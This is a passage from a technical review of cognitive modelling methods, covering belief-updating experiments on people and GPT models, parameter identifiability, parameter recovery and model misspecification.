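Mu and colleagues class both the less noisy and the very noisy students, together 49% of the total, as noisy Bayesians. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the less noisy group's coefficients have large standard errors, 0.81 for the evidence and 1.01 for the prior, so the data are compatible with ideal coefficients and with many others. In both groups the estimated prior coefficient is larger than the evidence coefficient, which suggests conservatism. (A sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses this.) El-Gamal and Grether had classified 18% of the students as conservative, and these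 estimates do not rule out such a group.

### A distribution instead of types

The number of types that can be estimated depends partly on how much data there is. Each student completed so few trials that Mu and colleagues could estimate no more than two or three types, though people may well vary continuously. Fitting each student separately would allow for this, but estimates from so few trials would be very noisy.

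Hierarchical Bayesian fitting is a compromise between these two approaches. ("Bayesian" here refers to the researcher's method and implies nothing about the subjects.) Each subject has their own parameters, and the model assumes that these come from a common distribution, often a normal one, whose mean and spread it estimates at the same time:

probability of a subject's parameters, given the data ∝ L(subject's choices | parameters) × probability of those parameters in the group

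This pulls uncertain estimates toward the group mean. Suppose the evidence coefficient has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across a group, and one subject's own trials give an estimate of 3.5 with a standard error of 1. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate for that subject is 1.9. With more trials, the standard error would shrink and the estimate would move back toward 3.5.

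Estimating each subject's parameters with a shared group distribution works badly when the assumed distribution has the wrong shape. If subjects fall into two clusters, a single normal distribution pulls the estimates for both toward the empty middle, and a mixture would describe them better. Using one group distribution for both people and language models also pulls their estimates toward each other, which shrinks the difference the researcher wants to measure. It is safer to give each kind of agent its own distribution while keeping the equations for belief and choice the same.

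### Asking for the probability itself

The economists Charles Holt and Angela Smith asked subjects to state probabilities, so researchers can observe their beliefs directly, without using a choice rule to infer them. Their 2009 experiments used two cups, one with 2/3 light balls and the other with 1/3, and up to four draws. Mu and colleagues focus on 22 subjects at the University of Virginia.

Holt and Smith rewarded honest answers with a lottery. The subject reports a probability r that the balls came from the first cup, and the experimenters draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below r, the subject wins the prize if the first cup was the real one. Otherwise, the subject wins with a probability equal to the random number. For a subject whose belief is p, the chance of winning is

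r × p + (1 − r²) / 2

which is highest when r = p. The penalty for a wrong report is small, though. Someone who believes 0.41 and reports 0.60 lowers the chance of winning by less than two percentage points. The procedure is also confusing, as Holt himself acknowledged, and the confusion may add noise of its own.

With stated probabilities, fitting the belief equation is close to ordinary regression, and the calculation error is the variation that the bias and the two coefficients don't explain. Mu and colleagues found two types of subject. The first type, 45% of the subjects, had coefficients close to the ideal and a calculation error of 0.91. The other 55% were conservative, with an error of 0.40. If the correct belief is 0.41, an error of one standard deviation moves it to 0.22 or 0.64 for the first type (h = 0.91), but only to 0.32 or 0.51 for the conservative type (h = 0.40). The conservative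 subjects were slightly more efficient, at 97% compared with 95%.

Half of the Californian students neglected the starting odds, while most of the Virginian subjects gave them too much weight. The two groups faced different cages and used different methods to answer, so it is hard to say why the results differ. Still, a single set of human coefficients should not serve as the human standard.

### The scale of decision efficiency

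To calculate a subject's efficiency, Mu and colleagues add up the correct probability of the cage the subject named on each trial, then divide by the ideal reasoner's total. A choice gets the same credit whether or not it turns out right, so luck doesn't affect the result. On the running trial, naming the first cage scores 0.41, compared with 0.59 for the ideal reasoner. With a prior of 2/3 and six marked balls out of six, naming the second cage scores 0.08, compared with 0.92 for the ideal reasoner.

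Efficiencies look high partly because guessing already gives a high efficiency. In the Californian trials the ideal reasoner is right about 70% of the time and a coin toss is right 50% of the time, so a subject who guesses on every trial has an efficiency of about 71%. Guessing gives about the same efficiency in Holt and Smith's design if all combinations of prior and sample size are equally common. An efficiency of 75% is therefore only slightly better than guessing.

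Efficiency also depends on the prizes. Mu and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes its expected payoff according to its own beliefs can choose optimally under every possible payoff only if those beliefs agree with Bayes' rule and it has no decision noise. Take an agent with no noise and both coefficients equal to 2. Since the coefficients are equal, its belief is always on the same side of 1/2 as the ideal one, and its efficiency in the cage task is 100% when the prizes are equal. On the running trial its belief in the first cage is 0.33. Now suppose that a correct answer pays $10 if it is the first cage and $6 if it is the second. The first cage becomes the better choice whenever its probability is above 6/16, or 0.375. The ideal reasoner, with a belief of 0.41, switches to the first cage and expects $4.13. The agent stays with the second and can expect only $3.52, a loss that its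 efficiency under equal prizes doesn't reveal. Mu and colleagues use their result to argue that a language model's beliefs matter and not just its choices, since its users have many different payoffs, which the researcher usually doesn't know.

### What a "subject" is when the agent is a language model

Mu and colleagues gave the same trials to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024). They matched each GPT "subject" to a person from the original experiments and gave it the same priors and draws. Each trial was a separate request, so the language model had no memory of earlier trials. They assigned each subject a random temperature between 0.01 and 1.2. Temperature controls how random the language model's choice of each next token is.

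Each student brings the same brain, and perhaps the same mistaken idea about probability, to every trial, whereas the GPT-4 subjects are all one neural network and differ only in temperature and the trials they faced. Any types the mixture model finds among them may therefore reflect a temperature setting that the researchers chose. This seems to have happened with GPT-3.5, which split into two types. The less noisy type had a mean temperature of 0.43, about half that of the other. Mu and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the mixture method can detect hidden differences. But the share of each type depends on the range of temperatures in the study, and a narrower range might have produced only one type.

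For people, the standard errors indicate how much the result might change with other students from the same population. For a language model, more requests make the standard errors smaller, but the result still applies only to one network, one prompt wording and one spread of temperatures.

Temperature also cannot replace decision noise. Both use the same softmax formula, but temperature acts on every token of a long written answer. A random choice early in the answer can change the whole calculation, and the result will look like calculation error.

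Researchers can define their agents in other ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (covered in a later section), fitted choice models to people, language models and standard algorithms in tasks with unknown rewards. Where a language model had a built-in thinking module, they switched it on and off under the same prompt, which gave them two agents that differed in one known respect. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, avoided sampling by calculating prior, likelihood and posterior ratios from the probabilities that language models assign to tokens. They found that updates were more consistent with Bayes' theorem in larger models. This is a test of consistency, whereas the cage task is a test of correctness.

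### Three generations of ChatGPT

The human results below for the six-ball task come from 79 students at the University of Wisconsin, who were tested with the Californian cages on one day and a seven-ball design on another. The stated-probability results are for Holt and Smith's task in Virginia.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-ball task: efficiency | 84.9% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
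| Six-ball task: accuracy | 59.4% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| Six-ball task: number of types | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Stated probabilities: efficiency | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Stated probabilities: accuracy | 58.1% | 84.0% | 98.2% | 87.4% |
| Stated probabilities: number of types | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Mu and colleagues describe this as a rise from subhuman to superhuman performance in three years. The stated-probability task supports the claim well, but in the six-ball task GPT-4o's lead in efficiency is only one percentage point, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.5 points, and the best of the three human types reached 99.5%. These results are now old, and even at the time a limited test of OpenAI's o1 gave an efficiency close to 100%, so there is little left to measure with the cage task in later systems.

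The fitted parameters are more informative than the scores. In the six-ball task, both GPT-3.5 types neglected the starting odds, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o had nearly ideal beliefs with some noise. In the stated-probability task, the calculation error was 2.8 and 2.1 for the two GPT-3.5 types, and 0.4 and 0.0025 for the two GPT-4o types. With a calculation error of 2.8, an error of one standard deviation turns a correct belief of 0.41 into 0.04 or 0.92. GPT-3.5's stated probabilities were almost unrelated to the correct ones.

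Language models also write out their working, which gives a partial check on the fitted parameters. Mu and colleagues had another OpenAI model, o3-mini, grade 500 answers from each version in the six-ball task, and they checked 50 per version by hand.

| Error in the written answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the starting odds | 82.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Miscalculates the posterior | 98.4% | 72.0% | 21.8% |
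| Names a cage that contradicts its own reasoning | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Names a cage that disagrees with Bayes' rule | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |

The first row is consistent with the fitted coefficients, since GPT-3.5 is the only version that often ignores the starting odds. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer, but here two different methods show the same defect.

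The other rows make "decision noise" harder to interpret. GPT-4 got the posterior wrong in 72% of its answers and contradicted its own reasoning in only 3%, so most of its randomness came from arithmetic errors. But the model for the six-ball task sets the calculation error to zero, so these errors can only appear as decision noise. A student with the same fitted noise may have hesitated between the cages without calculating anything. The parameter measures how unpredictable the choices are in both cases, but it doesn't identify the cause.

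GPT-4o calculated far better than GPT-4 but contradicted itself slightly more often. In the sample checked by hand, it gave the posterior as an exact fraction in 17 answers and then named the wrong cage in 7 of them. One of these fractions was 2612736/4200459, which is about 0.62. GPT-4 more often gave rounded decimals, which are easier to compare with 1/2.

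## Checking that the data can determine the parameters

GPT-4's decision noise could have come from poor arithmetic or from wavering between the cages, and only its written answers showed which. Choices alone leave many questions like this unanswered. A fitting program returns a value for every parameter even when the data can't determine it, so researchers have to check for this separately.

Sometimes two settings of the parameters give exactly the same probability to every possible choice, so no amount of data can distinguish them. More often the probabilities differ, but by too little for a realistic experiment to detect. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, therefore say that a model's parameters should map one-to-one onto its predictions and that researchers should be able to recover them from a reasonable amount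 of data.

### Parameters that no data can separate

The simplest example is the prize in the cage task. If a right answer is worth R to the agent, the choice rule becomes

probability of naming the first cage = 1 / (1 + exp(R × (1 − 2p) / s))

R and s appear only as a ratio, so researchers can estimate the noise only relative to the prize. Mu and colleagues set R to 1, which lets them estimate s but leaves its meaning ambiguous. A high fitted s may mean that the agent chooses erratically or that it doesn't much care about being right. The paid Californian students had lower fitted noise than the unpaid ones, and Mu and colleagues point out that this may reflect the $10 rather than steadier choices. Nobody knows what R is for a language model, so its fitted s is ambiguous in the same way.

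A less obvious case arises when an agent has no noise. Suppose that it also has no bias, and that both of its coefficients equal some positive number λ. Then

log odds of the agent's belief = λ × (log likelihood ratio + log prior odds)

The sum in brackets is the ideal log odds. Multiplying it by a positive λ cannot change its sign, so the agent always names the same cage as the ideal reasoner. On the running trial (a prior of 1/3 and four marked balls out of six), an agent with λ = 0.1 has a belief of 0.49 in the first cage and an agent with λ = 10 has a belief of 0.03, so both name the second cage every time.

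This is a problem for any comparison with an ideal reasoner, because an agent's errors show how strong its beliefs are, and a system makes fewer errors as it approaches the ideal. A system that never errs in the cage task could still be very overconfident.

Something similar happens if all the randomness comes from calculation error. The agent then names the first cage whenever

bias + b × log likelihood ratio + a × log prior odds + e > 0

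Dividing everything by h, the typical size of e, leaves the choice unchanged, so the data determine only the bias, b and a relative to h. Mu and colleagues also fitted this version to the Californian students. They set h to 1, found an evidence coefficient of 1.05 and a prior coefficient of 0.97, and could not reject the hypothesis that the students had ideal beliefs. But that test depends on the arbitrary choice of h. With h set to 2, both coefficients would have doubled and the fit would have been the same. The data do support the claim that the two coefficients are nearly equal, since their ratio is 1.08, compared with 1.28 in the version with decision noise. That version fits clearly better (a log likelihood of −1773 against −1847), so its finding of base-rate neglect has more support, but the finding still depends on which kind of noise the model allows.

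The third case concerns gambles. In prospect theory, the standard psychological model of risky choice, a gain of x dollars has a value of xʳ and a loss of x dollars has a value of −ℓ × xʳ, where ℓ is loss aversion. The value V of a gamble is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability as the agent perceives it. If d is decisiveness, the inverse of decision noise, then

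probability of choosing gamble 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−d × (V₁ − V₂)))

When every outcome is a loss, ℓ multiplies every term of V₁ and V₂, so the exponent depends on d and ℓ only through their product, d × ℓ. An agent that weighs losses twice as heavily as gains but chooses erratically (ℓ = 2, d = 0.5) is then indistinguishable from one that weighs them equally and chooses more consistently (ℓ = 1, d = 1).

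Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, ran into this problem when they compared 20 language models with 360 people. They replaced the two parameters with one decisiveness for gains and another for losses, and used the ratio of losses to gains as a proxy for loss aversion. This ratio equals ℓ only if the agent is equally decisive about gains and losses, and an agent might be more careful when it can lose. Gambles that mix gains and losses would separate loss aversion from such a difference in decisiveness. If r is 1 and the agent weighs probabilities correctly, an agent with ℓ = 2 tends to reject an even chance of winning $100 or losing $60, while an agent with ℓ = 1 tends to accept it, however decisive either of them is.

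### Parameters that realistic data cannot separate

Mu and colleagues prove that choices determine the bias, both coefficients and the decision noise s under three conditions: s is above zero, there is no calculation error, and the experimenter can use priors as close to 0 or 1 as necessary. When an agent is certain of the right cage, its error rate depends only on s, so choices at extreme priors determine s. Once s is known, the experimenter can convert each choice probability into a belief.

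They also give an example of how little this guarantee can be worth in practice. One agent has no bias, coefficients of 0.8 and noise of 0.2. The other has the same numbers divided by 100. With four marked balls out of six, the model gives the following:

| | Coefficients 0.8, noise 0.2 | Coefficients 0.008, noise 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior 1/3: belief in the first cage | 0.43 | 0.499 |
| Prior 1/3: names the first cage | 33.1% | 33.0% |
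| Prior 0.01: belief in the first cage | 0.03 | 0.491 |
| Prior 0.01: names the first cage | 0.9% | 0.02% |

At a prior of 1/3, the first agent's belief is close to the ideal 0.41, while the second has almost no opinion. Yet an experimenter would have to repeat the trial more than 800,000 times for the difference between their choice rates to reach twice its standard error.

The reason is that for beliefs near 1/2, the quantity 1 − 2p is almost exactly minus half the log odds. The choice rule then becomes

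probability of naming the first cage ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds / 2s))

The log odds are a sum of terms that each contain the bias or a coefficient, so dividing the bias, the coefficients and s by 100 changes almost nothing. The approximation fails when beliefs approach 0 or 1, because 1 − 2p stays between −1 and 1 while the log odds are unbounded.

A prior of 0.01 therefore helps. In 300 such trials, the first agent would have a 94% chance of naming the first cage at least once, and the second agent a 6% chance. Few people would sit through 300 trials with such an obvious answer, but a language model can easily complete them. However, any other source of rare errors spoils the inference. GPT-4o named a cage that contradicted its own reasoning in 4.6% of the graded answers, which would hide a difference between 0.9% and 0.02%.

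The severity of the problem also depends on the agent. The pooled Californian students had coefficients of about 2, which put many of their beliefs near 0 or 1. Their fitted noise was 0.38, with a standard error of only 0.02. The same trials would determine the noise much less precisely for an agent with weaker beliefs.

### Recovering known parameters

This kind of algebra becomes impractical for larger models, so researchers rely on parameter recovery, which Wilson and Collins (2019) describe in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. The researcher picks parameter values, simulates an agent with them, fits the model to the simulated choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. The researcher repeats this many times with different values and plots the estimates against the true values. The plot shows whether they agree, whether the estimates are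 too high or too low on average, and whether either problem is confined to part of the range. If the simulation uses the same number and kind of trials as the real experiment, parameter recovery tests the design as well as the code.

Wilson and Collins use the example of a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. They simulated 1,000 learners, each playing 1,000 trials with two slot machines that paid out with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Each learner keeps an estimated value for each machine and chooses between them by the softmax rule. After each play, it moves the chosen machine's value part of the way toward the payout, and the learning rate is the fraction of the distance it moves. Wilson and Collins recovered the inverse temperature (the inverse of decision noise) well when its true value was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, their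 estimates of both the inverse temperature and the learning rate were worse. At very high inverse temperatures, even learners whose inverse temperatures differ a lot behave almost identically, because they nearly always pick the machine with the higher estimated value.

A successful recovery therefore applies only to the range of values the researcher simulated. Wilson and Collins recommend matching this range to the estimates from the real data. Comparing people with language models means checking a range for each, because parameters that are easy to recover at human values may be hard to recover at a language model's.

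The recovered parameters can also reveal trade-offs. If the researcher drew the true values independently and the estimates are correlated, the fit has been exchanging one parameter for another. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, show how this comes about in a common learning model, where α is the learning rate and β the sensitivity to reward. A reward immediately adds αβ to the value of an option, and after k more trials

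αβ × (1 − α)ᵏ

of that is left. A learner with α = 0.1 and β = 10 and a learner with α = 0.5 and β = 2 both add 1 at first. Three trials later, 0.73 remains for the first learner and 0.13 for the second. Only this difference in fading separates the two parameters, so an experiment has to show how rewards from several trials ago affect choices.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that fitting such models is not a convex problem, so the search for the best parameters can stop at a local peak of the likelihood. Poor recovery may then result from the search rather than the experiment. Wilson and Collins suggest starting the search from many different points and keeping the best result.

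Some parameters also need more trials than others to be recovered accurately. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* simulated people with 25,000 trials each, and true and recovered values correlated above 0.97 for all six parameters. With 200 trials, as in one of the real experiments, the correlation fell to 0.85 for one parameter, v-ratio, but was above 0.98 for the other five. A correlation of 0.85 leaves about 28% of the variance unexplained. Estimates that noisy may be acceptable for comparing group averages, but they are a weak basis for ranking individuals.

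Researchers have also used recovery on a question very close to the one in the cage task. *Autistic traits, but not schizotypy, predict increased weighting of sensory information* examines why some people seem to rely more on what they see. They could have stronger sensory evidence or weaker prior expectations, and both would lead to similar behavior. In simulations, the correlation between true and recovered values was about 0.9 or higher for every parameter, so the experiment could distinguish the two explanations.

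All of these simulated agents follow the fitted model exactly, which no real agent does. Wilson and Collins therefore call successful recovery a best-case scenario.

### Confusion between models

The same method can show whether an experiment distinguishes one model from another. The researcher simulates data from each candidate model, fits all the candidates to each data set, and counts how often the model that generated the data is selected. These counts go in a table called a confusion matrix. In *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, which used 200 simulated data sets, every model was selected for its own data. In *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, one model was selected for 104 of its 120 data sets and a rival for 101 of its 120.

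The second result is good, but the comparison can still be wrong about individuals. Suppose these are the only two models and equally many people follow each. The comparison would pick the first model for 104 of every 120 people who follow it and, wrongly, for 19 of every 120 who follow the other. When it picks the first model for someone, the chance that the person follows that model is 104/123, or about 85%.

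### Flat likelihoods and the influence of the prior

Parameter recovery tests the experiment in general, while a profile likelihood shows whether a particular data set determines a parameter. The researcher fixes that parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the best log likelihood against the fixed value. If the curve has a sharp peak, the data determine the parameter, but if it is flat, the other parameters can make up for any change in this one. The values whose log likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

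The agent in the first section that named the second cage on eight of ten identical trials is an extreme example. Suppose its evidence coefficient is 1 and it has no bias. For any prior coefficient above about 0.49, some amount of noise makes the model predict the observed 20% rate of naming the first cage, with a log likelihood of −5.0, so the profile for the prior coefficient is flat above that value. The ten choices suggest only that the agent considers the first cage less likely than the second.

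Mu and colleagues' weak case is less extreme but still bad. An agent with coefficients of 0.8 and noise of 0.2 would have to make more than 3,000 choices in the Californian experiments before we could expect its profile likelihood to rule out noise close to zero, but the students made at most 20 each.

Bayesian fitting can hide a flat likelihood. The post *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) says that, in the broadest sense, a Bayesian model is identified if its posterior distribution is proper, meaning that the probabilities add up to 1. Any proper prior normally ensures this, so the program reports an estimate and an interval for every parameter, even when these come entirely from the prior.

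For example, suppose that in a badly designed cage experiment the log likelihood ratio always equals the log prior odds, so the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients. The agent ignores the starting odds (a = 0) and overreacts to the draws (b = 3). The researcher gives each coefficient a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Even with unlimited data, the fit will estimate both coefficients at 1.5, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 2.2, so an agent with complete base-rate neglect will appear to weight the starting odds and the draws equally. The researcher can catch this by comparing the posterior distribution of b − a with its prior, because the data will not have changed it.

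### Recovery in a study of people and language models

Zhang and colleagues ran a recovery test for their comparison of people and language models. In the harder of their two tasks, the agent chooses among four options for 300 rounds while the average rewards drift. Their model has an inverse temperature, a bonus for options whose value is uncertain, and a bonus for repeating the last choice. They simulated 100 agents and then estimated the mean of each parameter across agents and its spread (the standard deviation):

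| Parameter | True value | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature, mean | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.134 to 0.208 |
| Inverse temperature, spread | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.038 to 0.071 |
| Uncertainty bonus, mean | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.831 to 0.914 |
| Uncertainty bonus, spread | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.741 to 0.987 |
| Repetition bonus, mean | 5.450 | 5.412 | 4.893 to 5.951 |
| Repetition bonus, spread | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.214 to 0.352 |

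Every true value lies inside its interval, and the estimates show no obvious bias. This is good evidence that the procedure works for people, because Zhang and colleagues took the true values from their human estimates. It is weaker evidence for the language models, some of which had quite different estimates, including negative uncertainty bonuses. The real samples were also smaller, with 31 people and 15 runs for each version of a language model. If interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of agents, 15 runs would give intervals about 2.6 times as wide as the table's. The interval for the mean inverse temperature would then run from about 0.08 to 0.27.

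Zhang and colleagues also prove that the parameters are identifiable as long as no feature of the options (estimated value, uncertainty, or having been the last choice) is a fixed combination of the others. This condition excludes the kind of design failure in the previous example. However, the inverse temperature multiplies both bonuses in their model, so the choices directly determine only the products. The uncertainty bonus is then estimated by dividing its product by the inverse temperature. For an agent that chooses almost at random, the inverse temperature is close to zero, so a small error in it produces a large error in the bonus.

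### An inverse temperature at its upper bound

The opposite problem affects agents whose choices hardly vary. If an agent always picks the option it values most, each of its choices becomes more probable as the inverse temperature rises, and the likelihood has no peak. The estimate then goes as high as the software allows. Wilson and Collins describe an estimate at the edge of its permitted range as often, but not always, a warning sign. For a perfectly consistent agent, such an estimate is expected. Ge and colleagues, for example, represent their ideal agent by setting decisiveness to 1,000, their upper limit.

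Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) got estimates of this kind in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. They had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play a game of repeatedly choosing which of two planets to search for gold. For each combination of settings, they ran 200 games of 100 trials. In one version, both planets paid out 25% of the time, so a player had no reason to prefer either. People in an earlier study had split their choices about evenly. With the least random output settings, the models chose one planet on at least 80% of trials in 90% to 97% of games. DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after about 3% of failures, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

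Wang and colleagues then fitted a learning model much like the one in Wilson and Collins's example, with the inverse temperature limited to between 0 and 5. When both planets were equally rewarding, its group estimates were all between 4.998 and 5. They also computed the reliability of the estimates for individual games, which is roughly the share of the variation that reflects stable differences between games. Reliability was high for the learning rate and about zero for the inverse temperature. They attribute the zero to the upper bound rather than to noisy estimation. This seems right, because if every game's estimate is almost exactly 5, there are no differences between games to measure.

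They also conclude that the estimates reflect real determinism and not a distortion from the bound. The switching rates support the first half of this. The second half is doubtful. If the model codes rewards as 0 and 1, as the reported totals suggest, a planet that pays 25% of the time has a learned value of about 0.25, and a planet that the player has never visited has a value of 0. With an inverse temperature of 5, the model predicts that the player will switch with probability

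1 / (1 + exp(5 × 0.25)) ≈ 22%

To match the observed 3%, the inverse temperature would have to be about 14, so the bound seems to have distorted the fit. It may also have affected the finding that the language models learn slowly, since a change in the learning rate can compensate for a change in the inverse temperature. Refitting with a much higher bound would show whether the estimated learning rates stay low. Wang and colleagues say that fitting a richer model, such as one with a separate tendency to repeat choices, might show that the high estimates come from misspecification.

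### Goals and rationality

Every model so far assumes that the agent is trying to do well at the task. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation tries to work out both parts.

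For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior, so the behavior alone cannot rule out any goal. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, because the observer already knows what the agent would do in them.

The natural reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work either. Any combination of planner and reward that reproduces the behavior has to contain enough information to specify it, so none can be much simpler than a description of the behavior itself. Several absurd combinations come close to this minimum:

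- The agent wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The agent's only goal is to do exactly what it does, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent's goal is to avoid doing what it does, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A realistic account of a person, with human goals and a list of biases, is longer than any of these. Reversing both the goals and the planner gives another account of about the same length. The argument is not fully rigorous, since the length of a description depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. But adding a minus sign takes very little code in any ordinary language, so a reversed account of similar length is hard to avoid.

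The cage model contains such a twin. Reversing the signs of the bias and both coefficients turns a belief of p into 1 − p, which affects choices in the same way as reversing the sign of the prize. An agent that wants to be right but reads all the evidence backwards therefore makes the same choices as one that reasons perfectly and wants to be wrong. A researcher who found coefficients of −1 could not tell from the choices which of these agents had made them.

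Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about the goals or the planner, which they cannot get from observation alone. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share such assumptions. In the cage task, the method depends on assuming that an agent asked for the right cage tries to name it, which is usually reasonable.

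### Perception and learning

Models of perception have a related problem even when the goal is known. In *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) point out that different combinations of prior, likelihood and loss function can give results that data cannot tell apart, and propose a systematic way to test for this when designing experiments.

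A small example shows how it happens. An observer points to where a dot appeared. The observer's prior is centered on the middle of the screen with variance P, the senses add noise, and an unsteady hand adds variance t. The best estimate is the sensed position multiplied by a weight w between 0 and 1, which is smaller when the senses are noisier. The responses to a dot at a given position then have a variance of

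w × (1 − w) × P + t

A weight of 0.8 and a variance of 1 could come from an observer with a broad prior and a perfectly steady hand (P = 6.25, t = 0), or from one with a narrower prior and a less steady hand (P = 3, t = 0.52). If the experimenter then blurs the dot until the weight falls to 0.5, the first explanation predicts a variance of 1.56 and the second predicts 1.27, so measurements at both levels of blur together determine P and t.

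This agrees with more recent work. Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, also start from the worry that different processes can produce the same behavior. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* reaches a more optimistic conclusion than earlier research, proving that the components of Bayesian models are identifiable in principle under broad conditions, even if the researcher knows nothing in advance about the prior or how the senses encode the stimulus. In practice, recovering these components reliably often requires data from several levels of noise.

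Agents that are still learning add another complication. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers an observer who sees an agent's actions but not its rewards. One version of the problem assumes only that the agent has "no regret", meaning that its average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks toward zero. The observer can then learn which action is best by predicting that it is the one the agent took last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how large the rewards are. An agent choosing between rewards of 1 and 0.9 and another choosing between 1 and 0.1 may both end up taking the first option almost every time.

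The result is better if the agent keeps making softmax errors while its estimates of the rewards converge on the true values. With an inverse temperature of 5, an agent that has learned the rewards picks the better option 62% of the time when they are 1 and 0.9, and 99% of the time when they are 1 and 0.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can use these frequencies to estimate the rewards with an average error that shrinks over time, which confirms that a steady rate of error carries information that perfect choices lack. However, the observer has to know the inverse temperature and the sum of the rewards, so this does not solve the problem of separating reward from noise.

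### Designs and reports that reduce the problem

The most direct remedy is to ask agents for probabilities. The coefficients and the calculation error are then identifiable as long as the prior and the draws vary separately. For example, the noiseless agents with λ = 0.1 and λ = 10, whose choices are identical, would report 0.49 and 0.03. The procedure for rewarding honest reports can add confusion, as it did in Holt and Smith's experiments. An agent also may not act on the probability it reports, but the researcher can check whether it does by asking for both a probability and a choice on the same trials.

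Unequal prizes can also separate the coefficients from the noise, using only the agent's choices. Suppose that on the running trial a correct answer pays $10 if it is the first cage and $8 if it is the second. The first cage is then the better choice whenever its probability is above 8/18, or 0.444. The agent with coefficients of 0.8 and noise of 0.2 has a belief of 0.43, just below this threshold, and names the first cage about 47% of the time. The agent with coefficients of 0.008 and noise of 0.002 has a belief of 0.499 and names the first cage almost every time, because its noise is so small. Ten repetitions would probably be enough to tell these agents apart, whereas 800,000 repetitions with equal prizes barely distinguish them. With a language model the prizes are only words in a prompt, so this works only if the model chooses as if they were real.

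When a system's choices fit several sets of parameter values equally well, independent data, such as GPT-4's written answers, can distinguish between them. A researcher can also change something, such as the prize, that should affect only one parameter, and check that the estimates of the others don't change.

If none of this is possible, it is better to report what the data do determine, such as a ratio or product of parameters, or a range of values from a profile likelihood. Mu and colleagues do this with the Californian choices. They focus on whether the students' decisions were close to optimal, which they can estimate without knowing the students' beliefs. They also propose a weaker test of rationality, which requires only that the bias is zero and the two coefficients are equal. Both agents in their weak case pass it, and with equal prizes both have nearly the same decision efficiency.

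## Checking whether the model is wrong for the agent

Parameter recovery can't show whether a real agent follows the fitted model. Maximum likelihood finds the best-fitting parameters within one family of models, but it doesn't test whether the whole family is wrong.

Suppose a subject in the cage task looks only at the last ball drawn and names the first cage if that ball is marked. The model of Mu and colleagues uses only the number of marked balls. When four out of six are marked, the last one is marked two times out of three, so the subject names the first cage on 67% of those trials, whatever the starting odds, and on 83% of trials with five marked balls. The fitted parameters will therefore match those of an erratic reasoner who ignores the starting odds. The subject does ignore the starting odds but follows a fixed rule, and more trials would shrink the standard errors without correcting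 the mistake.

This kind of misspecification biases a comparison when the shared model suits one kind of agent better than another. If people weigh the prior and the draws roughly as the equations assume, but a language model follows a rule that the equations can't express, the language model's noise parameter will absorb much of the rule's effect, and its coefficients may be distorted too. The language model can then look noisier than people even if it is more consistent. Researchers therefore have to check the shared model separately for each kind of agent.

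### Absolute fit and simulated behavior

The Akaike criterion ranks models against each other, but the best of several bad models is still bad. Absolute fit is a matter of how close a model's predictions come to the choices themselves. One common measure is McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log likelihood of the model) / (log likelihood of pure guessing)

The score is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing and 1 for a model that predicts every choice with certainty. A low score can come from errors in the model or from randomness in the agent's choices. For example, if an agent picks one of two options with 70% probability, even the true model of that agent scores only 0.12.

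Repeating each trial many times removes the ambiguity. The share of repetitions on which the agent picks an option is the best prediction any model could make for that trial, so any gap beyond sampling error between this share and the model's prediction is misfit. Repeating trials is practical with language models but not with people, who get bored or remember their earlier answers.

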